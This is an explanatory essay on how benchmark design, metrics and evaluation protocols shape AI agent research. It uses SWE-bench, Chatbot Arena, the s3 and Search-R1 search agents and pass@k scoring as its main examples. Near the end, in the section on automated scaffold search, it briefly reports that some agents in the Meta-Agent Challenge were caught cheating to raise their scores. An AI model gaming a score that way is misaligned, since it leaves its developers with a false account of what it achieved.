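# How benchmark, metric and protocol choice shapes incentives in AI agent research

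## AI agents, the ways to improve them, and the parts of an evaluation

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a terminal command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. A team can improve an agent by retraining the model, improving its tools or rewriting the software around it, and often chooses among these by their effect on a benchmark score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Agents That Matter* that "agent development is driven by benchmarks". The people who design a benchmark therefore have some influence over which research gets done.

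### What an agent adds to a model

A language model on its own takes in one text and returns one text. Testing it requires a prompt, a response and a way to check the response. An agent also needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model's text into actions and feed the results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "agent harness". Any test of an agent also tests its scaffold, because the model can act only through it.

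Kapoor and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. On their reading of the existing definitions, a system is more of an agent when its environment is more complex, when it pursues goals with less instruction and supervision, and when the model's output determines what happens next. A program that spends an hour repairing a codebase is clearly an agent by these criteria, but a chatbot that can look up the weather barely qualifies.

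Acting over many steps makes agents harder to evaluate. An early mistake changes the files or web pages that later actions depend on, so errors compound. Runs are also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, capped each run at 4 US dollars, enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An agent's closing message is also weak evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by reporting that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

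### Five ways to improve one

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on improving agents, sorts methods by which component changes and by where the signal guiding the change comes from. This gives four strategies, labelled A1, A2, T1 and T2 (A for agent, T for tool). Each can be used in question answering with a search engine, where the model writes a search query based on the question, the engine returns documents, and the model reads them and writes an answer.

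In A1, developers train the model on the results of its tool calls. The model DeepRetrieval learned to write search queries this way. Its reward came from measures such as recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found, and did not depend on whether anyone could then answer the question. On a literature-search task, its recall reached 65.1%, against 24.7% for the comparison method.

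A2 moves the reward to the end of the process. Search-R1 let the model search and then write its answer, and rewarded it when the answer exactly matched the reference. This reward is closer to what a user wants, but it makes learning harder because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the query or the reading of the documents was at fault. Training took roughly 170,000 examples.

The other two strategies leave the agent's model unchanged, which is often the only option when a company sells access to a model but does not release its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Under T1, developers build a tool without tailoring it to a particular agent, so any agent can use it. The standard example is a dense retriever, a smaller model that represents queries and documents as lists of numbers and returns the documents closest to the query. A model first trained under A1 can also become a T1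 tool. For example, once its developers stop training DeepRetrieval, another agent can use it to write queries.

Under T2, the tool learns from how well a fixed agent performs with it. In s3, for example, a small search model fetches documents for a larger, fixed model and is rewarded when the larger model answers well. Jiang and colleagues also put most external memory under T2, such as the library of working programs that the Minecraft agent Voyager builds and reuses while its underlying model, GPT-4, stays fixed.

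A fifth option is to rewrite the scaffold by hand, which involves no training. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the interface human programmers use with one built for language models, and studied how its design affects the agent's performance. Such work often compensates for a quirk of one model. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly on long tasks as its context window filled up, even when they condensed the text in it. They changed the scaffold to clear the context and start again from a written handoff, which added some complexity, token use and delay. The survey counts prompt writing as a light form of adaptation, but its four labels suit methods with an explicit training signal, and a handwritten scaffold fits none of them well.

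In the table, A stands for the agent's model and T for its tools. O_tool is a score computed from what the tools return, and O_agent is a score computed from the agent's final output.

| Strategy | What developers change | What they maximise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | O_tool(A, T) | DeepRetrieval |
| A2 | A | O_agent(A, T) | Search-R1 |
| T1 | T | O_tool(T) | dense retriever |
| T2 | T, with A fixed | O_agent(A, T) | s3 |
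| Hand-written scaffold | prompts, interface, control code | no explicit objective; developers try changes and look at the results | SWE-agent |

A2 and T2 maximise the same quantity and differ only in which component can change. A score based only on final answers therefore cannot show which of the two produced an improvement. Many strong systems combine several of these strategies, which makes it even harder to identify the source of an improvement.

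### One repair task, from bug report to leaderboard

The parts of an evaluation are easiest to see in a single case. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checked each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username ending in a line break would pass. Grosse proposed starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`, which fixes the bug. Django's contributors kept the original `^`, since it behaves the same as `\A` here, and replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places.

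That report and its fix became a task in SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They collected 93,139 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept the 11,407 accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and edited the project's tests. They then ran each project's tests before and after applying the human fix, and discarded any candidate that failed to install or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped cases whose tests relied on names introduced by the fix, since no solver could guess them. This left 2,294 tasks.

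Each task record contains the text of the issue, a pointer to the code before the fix, the human fix, and two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they check the fix. The pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions and check whether a fix breaks something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later clean-up, in which three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The Django task is among them. (OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this subset, because of faulty tests and leaked solutions.)

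An evaluation harness is the code that runs agents on a benchmark, logs what they do and computes their scores. For this task, it first prepares the environment, an isolated copy of the old Django code with the right versions of its dependencies. The agent receives the issue text and the code, but not the tests. An agent with a command line might search for "UsernameValidator", open the file `validators.py`, edit two lines, and run a short script to confirm that the edited check rejects a name ending in a line break. Its final output is a patch, a file listing the lines to change.

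The next part is the grader, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a person, a second language model with written criteria, or, as in this example, a set of tests. The harness restores the original code, installs it, adds the tests, applies the agent's patch and runs everything. If the patch does not apply, the harness tries to repair its formatting, and if the patch still does not apply, the attempt scores zero. In Django 4.2's test file, which Debian's *test_validators.py* reproduces, the tests for both username validators include the name "trailingnewline" followed by a line break, and they pass only if the validator raises an error. The old pattern raises no error, so those tests fail until it is changed to use `\Z`.

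Grosse's version would also pass, although it differs from the official fix, because the tests check only how the code behaves. A clumsy patch that left the pattern alone and rejected line breaks in a separate check would pass too. The grader doesn't measure which of these a maintainer would prefer.

A metric then turns graded attempts into a number. For SWE-bench it is the percentage of tasks resolved. Write r_i = 1 if every test on both lists for task i passes, and r_i = 0 otherwise. With N tasks,

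score = 100 × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / N.

Grading gives no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of 51 older tests counts the same as no patch. Other metrics would score the same graded attempts differently. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%.

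The remaining part of an evaluation is the protocol, which sets how many attempts an agent gets, how much time or money it may spend, which tools and scaffolds it may use, and what developers must report. EvalScope, an open-source evaluation package, limits each task to 30 minutes. Even the number of tasks varies. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines and scores the other 484, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI expects its own omissions to make a negligible difference.

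Other choices of protocol also matter a great deal. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested models without agents. They used a simple keyword search to pick out files, gave those files to a model, and asked for a patch in one response. Claude 2, the best model in their original comparison, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The same model resolved 4.8% when they gave it the files that the human fix had edited, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files. By 2026 agents had replaced the one-shot format, and Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified. That result differs from the 2023 ones in having a better model, a working scaffold and an easier set of tasks, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

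Finally, scores go onto a leaderboard, and SWE-bench has more than one. According to the SWE-bench site, the main leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified accepts any system, from simple loops to complex ones that make several attempts and review them. A second leaderboard, Bash Only, runs every model in the same minimal scaffold with only a command line.

### The claim at issue

Jiang and colleagues argue that the choice of evaluation changes which adaptation strategies are worth pursuing, because methods trained on one kind of signal have an advantage when the benchmark scores that same kind. This is plausible, but their survey does not measure it. Measuring it would require applying all four strategies to the same tasks under matched conditions and checking whether their ranking changed with the metric. Jiang and colleagues say that no existing benchmark suite supports such a comparison.

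In the closest comparison Jiang and colleagues give, the T2 system s3 reached accuracy comparable to that of the A2 system Search-R1 with 2,400 training examples instead of 170,000. The two systems also differ in their underlying models and architecture, and Jiang and colleagues do not credit the gap to the strategy alone.

A tool's own score can improve while the agent's final score gets worse, as the original SWE-bench results show on a small scale. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit on code retrieved by keyword search from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, average recall of the files that needed editing rose from about 30% to 51%, but the share of tasks Claude 2 resolved fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The two other models they tested at these lengths also did worse. A researcher scored on recall would have picked the longest setting, although the shortest resolved the most tasks. The counts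 are tiny (roughly 45 tasks against 28), the models are old, and the experiment involved no training, so these results do not establish that metrics redirect research.

Leaderboard rules can also rule out some strategies entirely. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard fixes the scaffold and permits no tools beyond the shell, so neither a better hand-written scaffold nor a search tool trained like s3 can raise a score. Only a better model can. On the main leaderboard, all five strategies can raise a score, so a team that cannot train a large model can still compete.

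## How a benchmark score influences what researchers work on

A leaderboard's rules matter only to people who care about their rank, and researchers have at least four reasons to care. In some fields, their peers expect a comparison with the best published score. Companies publish scores in the tables that accompany a new model. Developers build training tasks that resemble the test, because training on them raises the score. And some teams now run programs that repeatedly rewrite an agent's scaffold and keep the versions that score higher. How much of this is harmful depends on what these people would have done instead, and an economic model from 1991 helps in thinking about that.

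### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure part of what a worker produces. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

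In the model, an employer (the "principal") hires a worker (the "agent", not an AI agent). The worker divides attention between measured work, *m*, and unmeasured work, *u*. The employer sees only a noisy signal of *m*, and pays a fixed sum plus a reward, *a*, for each unit of that signal. The worker's private cost depends only on the total, *m* + *u*, and the worker is happy to work up to some limit without any reward.

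In a numerical example, that limit is 10 units a week and the private cost is (m + u − 10)²/2. The employer's benefit is √(m × u), so measured work is worth nothing without some unmeasured work. In agent research, m might be work on raising a benchmark score, and u might be checking that the method also works elsewhere.

With a fixed wage (a = 0), the worker puts in 10 units and is willing to split them evenly, which gives a benefit of √25 = 5. If a = 2, each unit moved from u to m earns the worker 2 and requires no extra effort, so u drops to zero. The worker then adds measured work until the cost of one more unit, m − 10, equals the reward of 2.

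| Reward per measured unit (a) | Measured work (m) | Unmeasured work (u) | Total effort | Employer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The worker works harder and the measured output more than doubles, but the benefit is gone. Even a reward of 0.1 is enough to cause this. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under these assumptions the best linear contract pays a fixed wage, even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

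This all-or-nothing result assumes that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes for the worker, and that nothing else draws the worker towards u. The more general version of the model drops the first assumption and supposes that the worker does some of the unmeasured work anyway. If the employer can measure m exactly, the best reward is then

a = B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu).

B_m and B_u are the benefits of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C_mu is how much an extra unit of measured work raises the cost of the next unit of unmeasured work, and C_uu is how much an extra unit of unmeasured work raises that same cost. When B_m, B_u and C_uu all equal 1, the best reward is 1 if the two kinds of work do not interact (C_mu = 0), 0.5 if they compete (C_mu = 0.5), and 1.5 if doing one makes the other easier (C_mu = −0.5).

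Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory does not imply that rewarding benchmark scores is always bad. Building better debugging tools to raise a score probably makes a team's other work easier too, whereas tuning a prompt to one benchmark's quirks only takes time away from that work. The analogy with employment is also loose, because an employer sets a worker's reward with the whole job in mind, while the rewards for topping a leaderboard come from reviewers, customers and investors who each want something different. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. A research field could divide its labour the same way if someone funds the people whose work leaderboards don't measure.

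### Rank and publication

The most direct evidence on how researchers respond to leaderboards comes from interviews, and there are few of them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and by referral. Researchers in natural language processing reported pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about language model leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations.

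These answers fit the idea that benchmark pressure is strong in fields that build models and weak in fields that only use them. But the sample is tiny, and Sadeghi and colleagues say they did not aim for general causal claims. A researcher who feels pressure to report a comparison may still keep working on the same problem.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) studied 212 entries on two SWE-bench leaderboards: Lite, which has 300 tasks, and Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Lite grew faster until mid-September 2024. Verified caught up over the next two months, when each board had 41 entries. By September 2025, Verified had 133 entries and Lite had 79, the latest of which dated from June.

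OpenAI's release plausibly caused the move, but the only evidence is the timing. Better models and new companies arrived in the same months, and there is no comparison benchmark that went without such a release. The move was also a change in where teams reported their results. Both leaderboards test bug repair in the same Python projects, so a team could switch without changing its research.

### Scores in product launches

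Martinez and Franch linked 76 of the 212 entries to publicly available products, such as the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. On Verified, these entries had a median score of 55.8%, against 39.6% for entries without a commercial product. A company with more money can afford both a stronger model and a larger sales team, so this gap doesn't show that a high score sells a product. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were using scores on one popular leaderboard to judge billions of dollars of investment, but this is a commentator's estimate of the leaderboard's influence.

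The way companies present their scores is easier to document. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models, and Marie (2026) compared their announcements in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. These scores are not directly comparable because they come from separate runs under different and only partly disclosed conditions. Google and Meta evaluated their own models and took many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements.

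Test conditions can change a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's and Google's tables, but 68.3% in Meta's. That 7-point gap is four times the gap between the top three models on DeepSWE. Marie worries that a company will search for the best configuration for its new model and compare the result with older or less carefully tuned runs of competitors' models. But some discrepancies favor the competitor. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scores 50.3% in Meta's table, nearly double the 26.9% that Anthropic reports.

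*good leaderboards gamed* (Reiter, 2025) describes an earlier dispute of this kind, in which Alejandro Cuadron reran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter attributes the gap to OpenAI adjusting the test in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but that made comparison with other systems meaningless. Cases like these show that a company can gain several points without improving its model, which gives it a reason to put engineers on the test setup, though they don't show how much work any company has moved there.

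### Goodhart's law and the best of ten runs

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to conflate under this name. They write G for the true goal and M for the measure used in its place.

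Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest score favors high error as well as high performance on the goal. Only an exact measure avoids this. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. For example, a benchmark with some faulty tests may separate weak agents from good ones quite well, yet provide little information about which of two agents is better when both solve nearly all the tasks with sound tests.

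In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, training a model on leaked solutions raises its score on those tasks without making it better at new ones. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims, such as a company that wants a high rank on a leaderboard whose operators want accurate rankings.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple case, in which M is G plus error. When the error follows a normal distribution, the effect is weak. But if extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores, so raising M further tends to lower G. Ordinary variation between runs resembles normally distributed error, while a grader flaw that gives full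 marks to an agent that did nothing is closer to the extreme kind.

Even the weak case can change a ranking. Suppose a team has k equally good variants of an agent, tests each once and publishes the highest score. If the noise in a run is normal and independent, with standard deviation σ, then

expected published score = true level + σ × e_k,

where e_k is the expected largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With a σ of 2 points, the best of ten variants scores about 3 points above its true level. A rival that is truly 2 points better but submits only once will on average finish a point behind.

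If the team reruns the winner, its expected score returns to the true level. Averaging four runs of every variant before choosing would halve σ and therefore the bias. Testing many variants is still worthwhile because real variants differ in quality. If their true levels also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants scores about 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead comes from a real difference in quality.

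### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns models rather than agents. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that between January and March 2025 Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the site, Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. A company could publish the score of one variant and withhold the others.

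In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators say that their policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more models.

Estimates of how much a company gains differ widely. Singh and colleagues summarise their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from 20 variants, so neither figure is a safe guide to the size of the effect. LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrarily chosen variance, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

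Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena. The copies received 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies, correctly, that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. But a company free to report only the higher score would have gained places from noise alone. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the better of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high.

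LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after release, so fresh votes gradually remove the bias. This agrees with the arithmetic, and it is an advantage over benchmarks where a company runs the test once and the score is never updated. Continued voting helps less on launch day, when the company announces its rank. If a company has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena now plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

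Both parties have a stake. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena is defending its own product. The count of 27 variants also doesn't establish what Meta was trying to do. Developers normally finish with several candidate models and have to choose one, and LMArena regards helping them choose as part of its purpose.

### Training on tasks that resemble the test

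A developer who wants to raise a score by more than chance can train on tasks like those in the test. For software agents, ready-made collections of such tasks include SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, which both copy the task format of SWE-bench. SWE-Gym gathers tasks from real projects, while SWE-smith produces many more by planting bugs in working code. Other collections, such as R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, use the same format. These papers report results on SWE-bench, so the benchmark has clearly shaped the collections. It is less clear that they would have been different without it, because tests that run automatically are a convenient source of reward for any coding agent.

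These collections make some research easier to start. A team that wants to train an agent on the outcome of the agent's work (A2) can begin immediately with Python bugs, but would have to build its own environments and graders for a task like planning a database migration. This is a reason to expect more research on bugs, though the collections alone don't show that this has happened.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of training on test-like data. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also checked each version's general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

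| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Only the data changed, so the data caused the gain. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the same gain might not appear on the live site. At least part of it may, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. The experiment tested how a model responds to data, so it doesn't show whether companies use their Arena data this way. Singh and colleagues infer from the stakes that they probably do.

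### Programs that search for a higher score

In automated scaffold design, a score guides development without a human judging each change. The early systems ADAS and AFlow, both from 2024, treat an agent as a program or a workflow. *ReCreate* (2026) describes them as repeatedly proposing a new design, running it, and keeping designs that score well. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, so a later round can branch from any of them, not just the current best.

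*SIA* (2026) writes the loop as a formula:

A_(g+1) = F(A_g, τ_g, E_g, U).

In each generation, a language model reads the current scaffold, the full log of its runs on the evaluation tasks, its scores and the task description, then writes the next scaffold. ADAS and AFlow relied on the scores alone, which *ReCreate* criticises as too coarse a guide. Unlike a score of zero, a log can show why an agent failed, for example because it misread an error message. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) goes further by comparing logs across tasks and lines of descent, which improves each edit without additional test runs.

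Here the score causes a change in the work, because the procedure that picks the next design uses it as an input. If developers replaced the share of tasks solved with a score that also counted cost, the same procedure could keep different scaffolds. The interviews and leaderboard records do not support as firm a conclusion about human researchers, who have other reasons for what they do.

The search also makes selective reporting worse, because it can test far more variants than a person would. With run noise of 2 points, the best of 100 equally good scaffolds scores about 5 points above its true level. The remedy is to search on one set of tasks and report the score on another, as *ADIAS* (2026) does in comparing several of these systems. *ADIAS* also finds that a search limited to prompts or preset components is easier to control but cannot add a module that the agent lacks, while a search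 over the whole code could produce better agents but is much harder.

In mid-2026, it was still unclear how much scaffold work coding agents could take over. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) gave them a time budget and asked them to build agents for several benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Only 5 of the 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built baseline, and 4 of those 5 used Claude models. None fully beat it on SWE-bench. The results also mark the runs in which cheating was detected, since an agent told to raise a score may do so in ways its developers did not intend.

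## How the definition of success favours some methods over others

The definition of success may influence whether a research group trains a model or a tool. Jiang and colleagues claim that a metric favours methods trained on the same kind of signal, and experiments on question answering partly support this.

### Scoring the tool call or the final answer

If a benchmark reports retrieval recall or the share of tests passed, an A1 developer can train on the benchmark's own metric. An A2 developer has the same advantage when a benchmark compares final answers with a reference (exact match) or uses another language model to judge them. Jiang and colleagues warn that this could lead to benchmark co-adaptation, in which methods evolve to suit one evaluation without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Their example is a coding agent that learns to write code that passes tests but is hard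 to read and maintain.

The first part of this argument is nearly true by definition, while co-adaptation is a prediction. In coding, the two kinds of metric are also hard to separate, because the agent's final output is a patch and the benchmark grades it by running tests. The survey lists SWE-bench under both A1 and A2. Search is a better test of the argument, since a system can find the right documents and still answer wrongly. One example in the survey is BGM, which adds a model that converts search results into a form the answering model can use more easily. This raised answer accuracy by a relative 38%, but recall would not reflect the gain because it measures only what the search returned.

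The most useful data come from *s3* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025), which compares its own T2 search model, also called s3, with the A2 system Search-R1 on six sets of general-knowledge questions. It scores every answer in two ways. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to a reference, apart from details such as capital letters. "Generation accuracy" also accepts an answer that contains the reference, or that a language model judges to contain it. If the reference is "Barack Obama", a full sentence naming him fails exact match but passes generation accuracy.

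| Source of the documents | Model that writes the answer | Generation accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (A2) | Search-R1 itself | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| s3 (T2) | fixed 7-billion-parameter model | 56.1% | 17.7% |
| Search-R1 (A2) | the same fixed model | 54.0% | 17.3% |

s3 beats Search-R1 by 3 points on generation accuracy but loses by 26 on exact match. When the fixed model that s3 uses answered from Search-R1's documents (last row), the exact-match score fell to 17.3%, about the same as with s3's documents. Search-R1's large lead on exact match therefore comes from how it writes its answers. Its training rewarded exact matches, which taught it to answer in a few words. A T2 method cannot teach that because it does not train the answering model, though a better prompt might have helped.

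The reversal depends on whether a metric rewards something the strategy can change. The division between tool metrics and answer metrics does not explain it, because both of these metrics score the final answer. The choice of metric also followed the choice of method. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used exact match as both the training reward and the test score, while the s3 paper used generation accuracy for both.

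One experiment in the s3 paper comes close to isolating the effect of a metric on training. Jiang and colleagues trained the s3 searcher with several rewards and had Claude 3 Haiku write the answers. With generation accuracy as the reward, s3 averaged 58.9% on the general questions. With exact match it averaged 50.5%, slightly below the 51.1% that Haiku reached with a plain, untrained search. A likely reason is that Haiku, which was kept fixed, rarely produced an exact match whatever documents it received, so s3 could learn very little from the reward.

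Generation accuracy is probably the better measure of whether an answer is correct. In a sample of 1,000 answers, it accepted 96.4% of those that human annotators considered correct, while exact match accepted 15.8%. But the gap depends on how wordy the answers are, and Search-R1 loses only 9 points under exact match. Generation accuracy can also wrongly count "not true" as a match for "true", so the researchers removed yes-or-no questions from the training data.

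Training on a tool metric can also improve final answers. The s3 paper reports that DeepRetrieval, which learned from retrieval rewards alone, raised Haiku's accuracy from 44.1% to 52.3% with the same keyword search engine, even though the paper describes search metrics such as recall as disconnected from answer quality. An A1 method can therefore do well on an A2 benchmark, even without a built-in advantage.

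### Measuring what a tool contributes

Because a final score alone can't show how much a trained tool contributed, Jiang and colleagues say that a T2 evaluation needs a counterfactual comparison, which runs the same agent A with the new tool T and with a baseline tool T_0:

contribution of T = O_agent(A, T) − O_agent(A, T_0).

The s3 results allow this calculation for three fixed answering models. "Repeated search" in the table is IRCoT, a method in which an untrained model alternates between reasoning and searching.

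| Fixed answering model | Plain search | Repeated search, untrained | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5% | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6% | 53.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1% | 54.0% | 58.9% |

With each model, s3 scores 7 to 8 points higher than plain search, which is encouraging because its training used only the 14-billion-parameter model. But plain search fetches three documents once, while s3 can search several times. An untrained model that searches repeatedly already gains about 3 points, so s3's training accounts for the other 4.5 to 4.9. Both baselines are legitimate, and a developer who reports only the weaker one will make the tool look better.

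How much a tool helps also depends on the tasks. With Haiku as the fixed model, Search-R1's searcher beat plain search by almost 7 points on the general questions. On medical questions, with medical literature added to the documents, it scored 71.8% against 74.6% for plain search. Its training had included no medical data. A benchmark of only general questions would not have shown that it could do worse than plain search.

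Swapping tools can also mislead if the agent has learned to work with one of them. Suppose an agent trained with a good search engine scores 60%, and its score drops to 40% when a researcher swaps in a poor one. The good engine appears to add 20 points. But an agent trained with the poor engine from the start might have learned to rephrase its queries and check its sources, and scored 52%. A developer choosing between the engines would then gain only 8 points from the better one.

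Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest also making the tool gradually worse during the test, to see how sensitive the agent is to the tool's quality. That still doesn't show what the agent would have learned with another tool, which would require training a second agent. The problem is smaller for s3 because its answering models are standard ones that nobody trained to work with either searcher.

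### The 70-fold difference in training data

Jiang and colleagues say Search-R1 used about 70 times as much training data as s3. This matches the raw counts (170,000 / 2,400 ≈ 71), but the ratio changes a lot depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Search-R1 | s3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Search-R1's training set against examples s3 used | 170,000 | 2,400 | 71 |
| Examples processed, including repeats | 256,000 | 2,400 | 107 |
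| Questions needed, including those s3 filters out | 170,000 | about 5,800 | 29 |
| Training time in minutes | 3,780 | 114 | 33 |

The second row uses the training settings that Jin and colleagues report, 500 steps of 512 examples each. The third row accounts for s3's data filtering, which started with 169,615 questions and removed yes-or-no questions and those a model could already answer with plain search. This left 70,286, or 41%. At that rate, getting 2,400 questions requires filtering about 5,800. The ratio for training time is lower than the headline figure because each s3 step takes three times as long. The 114 minutes exclude the filtering.

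On any of these counts s3 used far less data, but it is much less clear that the difference comes from training a tool instead of an agent. Search-R1 used 170,000 examples, and nobody has shown that it needed that many. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained another A2 search agent on 8,148 questions, only 3.4 times as many as s3. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) describes a similar agent whose reinforcement learning used 8,142 questions, after a warm-up on 805 examples. The survey describes R1-Searcher's training as similar in scale to Search-R1's, which is wrong if scale means the number of questions.

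R1-Searcher doesn't prove that A2 is equally efficient either. It selected questions by difficulty and had the model attempt each one 16 times, about 130,000 attempts in total. It also used a different search index and different metrics from s3, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable. But the gap between R1-Searcher and Search-R1, which both use A2, is about 21-fold, so the choice of system can matter a great deal within one strategy.

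The survey is inconsistent about this. In one passage, Jiang and colleagues decline to credit the gap to the strategy alone, but in another they attribute it to the narrower skill that a T2 tool has to learn. Jiang is also first author on the s3 paper. A fair test would train both kinds of system on the same questions and record their accuracy after 2,000, 8,000 and 170,000 questions.

### One success or eight in a row

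The choice of metric also matters when an agent attempts each task more than once. Let p_i be the chance that the agent succeeds at task i on one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p_i)^k, so for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, and pass^k = p_i^k.

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can get very different scores. For example, one agent might always solve the same 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task.

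| Agent | Average success on one attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any other agent with a 60% average will have a pass@8 between 60% and 99.9% and a pass^8 between 1.7% and 60%.

In practice nobody knows p_i, so researchers run n attempts at a task and count the successes, c. They then ask what would happen if they drew k of those attempts at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimates are

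pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

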